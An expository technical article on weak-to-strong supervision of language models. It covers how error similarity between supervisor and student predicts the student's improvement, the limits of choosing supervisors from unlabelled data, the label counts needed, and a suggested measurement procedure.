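Two models that each answer 80% of yes/no questions correctly, with full confidence, would agree on 68% of them if their errors were independent. If they agree on 84%, both are wrong on 12%, and their similarity is 0.5. If they are never both wrong, they agree on only 60%, and their similarity is −0.25. Agreement can be measured without correct labels, and a small labelled sample is enough to estimate the accuracies a₁ and a₂.

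The less similar the student and supervisor were, the more the student improved on its own accuracy before training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. On average, the untrained student scored 75.1%, the supervisor 79.2%, the trained student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%. The student therefore improved by 7.4 points but beat the supervisor by only 3.3, for a PGR of 0.46.

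Much of that correlation overlaps with the accuracy gap between the supervisor and the untrained student. After controlling for that gap, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so similarity accounts for about 12% of the variation that the gap leaves unexplained. One reason for the overlap may be that a student that knows nothing about a task, and gives each of two answers a probability of 50%, has a similarity of exactly 0 with any supervisor and also has the most room to improve. The remaining link is statistically significant, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish cause, which would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

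A breakdown of the test questions gives some support to the proposed cause, complementary knowledge. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, so it was using knowledge of its own. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, which the paper attributes to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Some of that 42.2% could be chance, because two copies of a model trained on different labels will differ on borderline questions anyway.

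### Are capable models' errors converging?

The same paper compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. It sorted them into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to other developers' models in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of this trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

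*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models make more similar errors, as do models that share a developer or base architecture. It cautions that better models may favor some wrong answers because they are closer to the truth. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for tempting wrong answers by using the other models in its sample to estimate how often a pair should share one. CAPA's chance term instead treats all wrong options as equally likely. This doesn't affect yes/no tasks, which have only one wrong answer, but it could inflate the trend across the 130 models.

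Recent models' errors can be highly correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But three models are too few to show whether this similarity changes with capability.

If the trend continues, a future supervisor will have less to teach a student of similar ability. Suppose the supervisor is right on 80% of questions and the untrained student on 90%. The supervisor could in principle correct all the student's mistakes if it shares none of them, but it can't correct any if it shares them all. In both cases, the student is already 10 points ahead of the supervisor before training. Convergence therefore threatens the student's improvement over its starting point more than its lead over the supervisor.

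It is unclear whether a wider gap would restore some of the lost difference, because the 130-model comparison looks at models of similar accuracy, while a wide gap pairs models of different accuracy. The results on shared developers suggest that using a supervisor from another developer might be an easier way to get that difference, but none of these studies tested whether doing so produces a better student.

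### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

Li and Cai prove that no rule can always choose the gap well without correct labels. Even knowing the supervisors' accuracy exactly wouldn't be enough, since in their earlier example the same average error of 5 left the student with an error of either 3 or 6.

A second construction shows what unlabelled data leave open. Let u, z and v be independent quantities that are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student's features can express u and z but not v. There are two supervisors:

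- Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z.
- Supervisor 2 answers −2u + z − v, so its student learns −2u + z.

The true answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other. Everything the developer can observe, including the trained students, is the same in both worlds.

| True answer | Supervisor | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 1 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
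| ½u + v | 2 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| −½u − v | 1 | 11.25 | 8.25 | 3 |
| −½u − v | 2 | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |

A rule that always picks supervisor 1 is right in the first world and badly wrong in the second. This happens because the supervisors' disagreements show how their errors differ, but not any error they share. Adding the same function to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. In both worlds, the supervisor with the positive gain produces the worse student.

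Training the student on the mean of the two supervisors' answers is a good hedge here, because the student's error is 2.25 in both worlds. The best mixture has an error of 2, with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, but which supervisor should get the larger weight depends on the world. No rule that sets the weights without labels can guarantee an expected error less than 0.25 above that of the best mixture.

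The example is unusual because both supervisors are poor. Always answering zero would have an error of 1.25, lower than either supervisor's, and in each world one supervisor's answers are negatively correlated with the truth. A developer who could assume that both supervisors were better than guessing could rule out both worlds. But the same problem arises with good supervisors. Suppose they answer 3z + u and 3z − u, and the truth is either 3z + ½u or 3z − ½u. Their errors are then 0.25 and 2.25, against a true signal of 9.25, and the developer still can't tell from unlabelled data which one is better.

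### What a few correct labels buy

Very little information is missing, at least for this kind of student. Write s₁ and s₂ for the predictions of two candidate students. Then

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = mean(s₁²) − mean(s₂²) − 2 × mean(truth × (s₁ − s₂))

The developer can compute the first two terms from unlabelled data. The last is a single average, which correct labels on a random sample of inputs can estimate. With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student has. Li and Cai show that choosing the mixture with n correct labels costs, on average, at most

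v × (m − 1) / n

more squared error than the best possible mixture, where v is an upper limit on the mean squared label for any input. With v = 1, five supervisors and 400 labels, the expected cost is at most 0.01. In the two-world example v is 2.25, so ten labels already guarantee a smaller expected loss than equal weights. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

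Whether the student will beat its supervisor is a separate question. The number of labels needed to answer it grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many labels. In simulations that allowed a 10% chance of getting the sign of at least one gain wrong, about 100 to 110 labels were enough for up to 256 candidates whose gains all depended on the same unknown average. When the candidates were unrelated, two candidates required 175 labels and 256 required 749.

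Random samples can miss rare kinds of input. If one kind makes up 1% of the data, a random sample of 100 labeled examples will include none of it 37% of the time. Choosing between supervisors that differ mainly on those inputs would then be a guess.

With enough correct labels, a developer should train the student on them directly and forget the supervisors. Li and Cai put the crossover at roughly

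n ≈ σ² × (d − k) / R

where σ² is the noise in the correct labels, d is the number of directions the student would effectively have to learn, k is the number of averages needed for the choice, and R is the error that even the best mixture leaves above the ceiling. With σ² = 1, d = 500, k = 4 and R = 0.5, the supervisors stop being worth using at about 1,000 labels. R isn't observable, so this is a guide to what matters more than a formula to apply.

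All of the calculations above assume squared error and a student whose predictions are linear in its labels, so that training on the average of two sets of labels gives the average of the two students. Full fine-tuning breaks the linearity assumption, and so does tuning the training settings separately for each supervisor. The impossibility result holds for any training method, because the weak labels and the unlabelled inputs determine the candidate students, apart from randomness in training, and either student could still be closer to the truth.

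### Why the score can work anyway

Xue and colleagues assume that the supervisor is the best fit to the truth that its principal features allow, apart from some shrinkage, so its labels reveal a good deal about the truth. Li and Cai analyse this case too. They show that if the developer knows the training rule exactly, unlabelled data determine the parts of the truth that at least one supervisor's rule preserves, but no others. This is sometimes enough to choose the supervisor without any correct labels, but not in general. Li and Cai do not assume that such a rule is known for language models used as supervisors.

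The tests also made ranking the supervisors easier than it might be in practice. The molecule supervisors ranged from one pass of pretraining to 50, and the language models from tens of millions of parameters to several hundred million. Over such a range, a score that picks up general quality will do well even if it sometimes misorders similar supervisors, so it could correlate well across 28 supervisors and still lead to a bad choice between the top two.

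It is an open question how often a more accurate supervisor fails to produce a better student in real models. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its student's quality was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did, but simulations can't show which case is typical of real models.

### What to measure, and in what order

1. Set aside some correct labels from the task the student will actually face, with extra examples of any rare but important kind of input. In the standard experiment these labels exist already, because the supervisor trains on correct ones. If people are the supervisors, getting them means slower and more careful checking.
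2. With the student fixed, compute the representation score for every possible supervisor under several values of α and β, and drop those that do badly under nearly all of them. This step takes no fine-tuning.
3. Train the remaining supervisors. Measure their accuracy and the similarity of their errors to the untrained student's. Between two supervisors of about the same accuracy, the less similar one is the better bet, though the evidence for this is only a correlation.
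4. Train the student on labels from the best two or three, and on the average of their labels. Then compare the results by labelling questions on which the students disagree. Suppose two students disagree on 10% of yes/no questions and one is 2 points more accurate overall. It is then right on 60% of the disagreements, and about 100 labels on those questions show the difference as clearly as 1,000 labels on random ones. The same test can compare students of different sizes, which the representation score can't.
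5. Check the winner against the student as it was before training, and against a copy trained only on the correct labels available for training. Keep the labels for this final test separate from those used to train that copy or to choose the winner.
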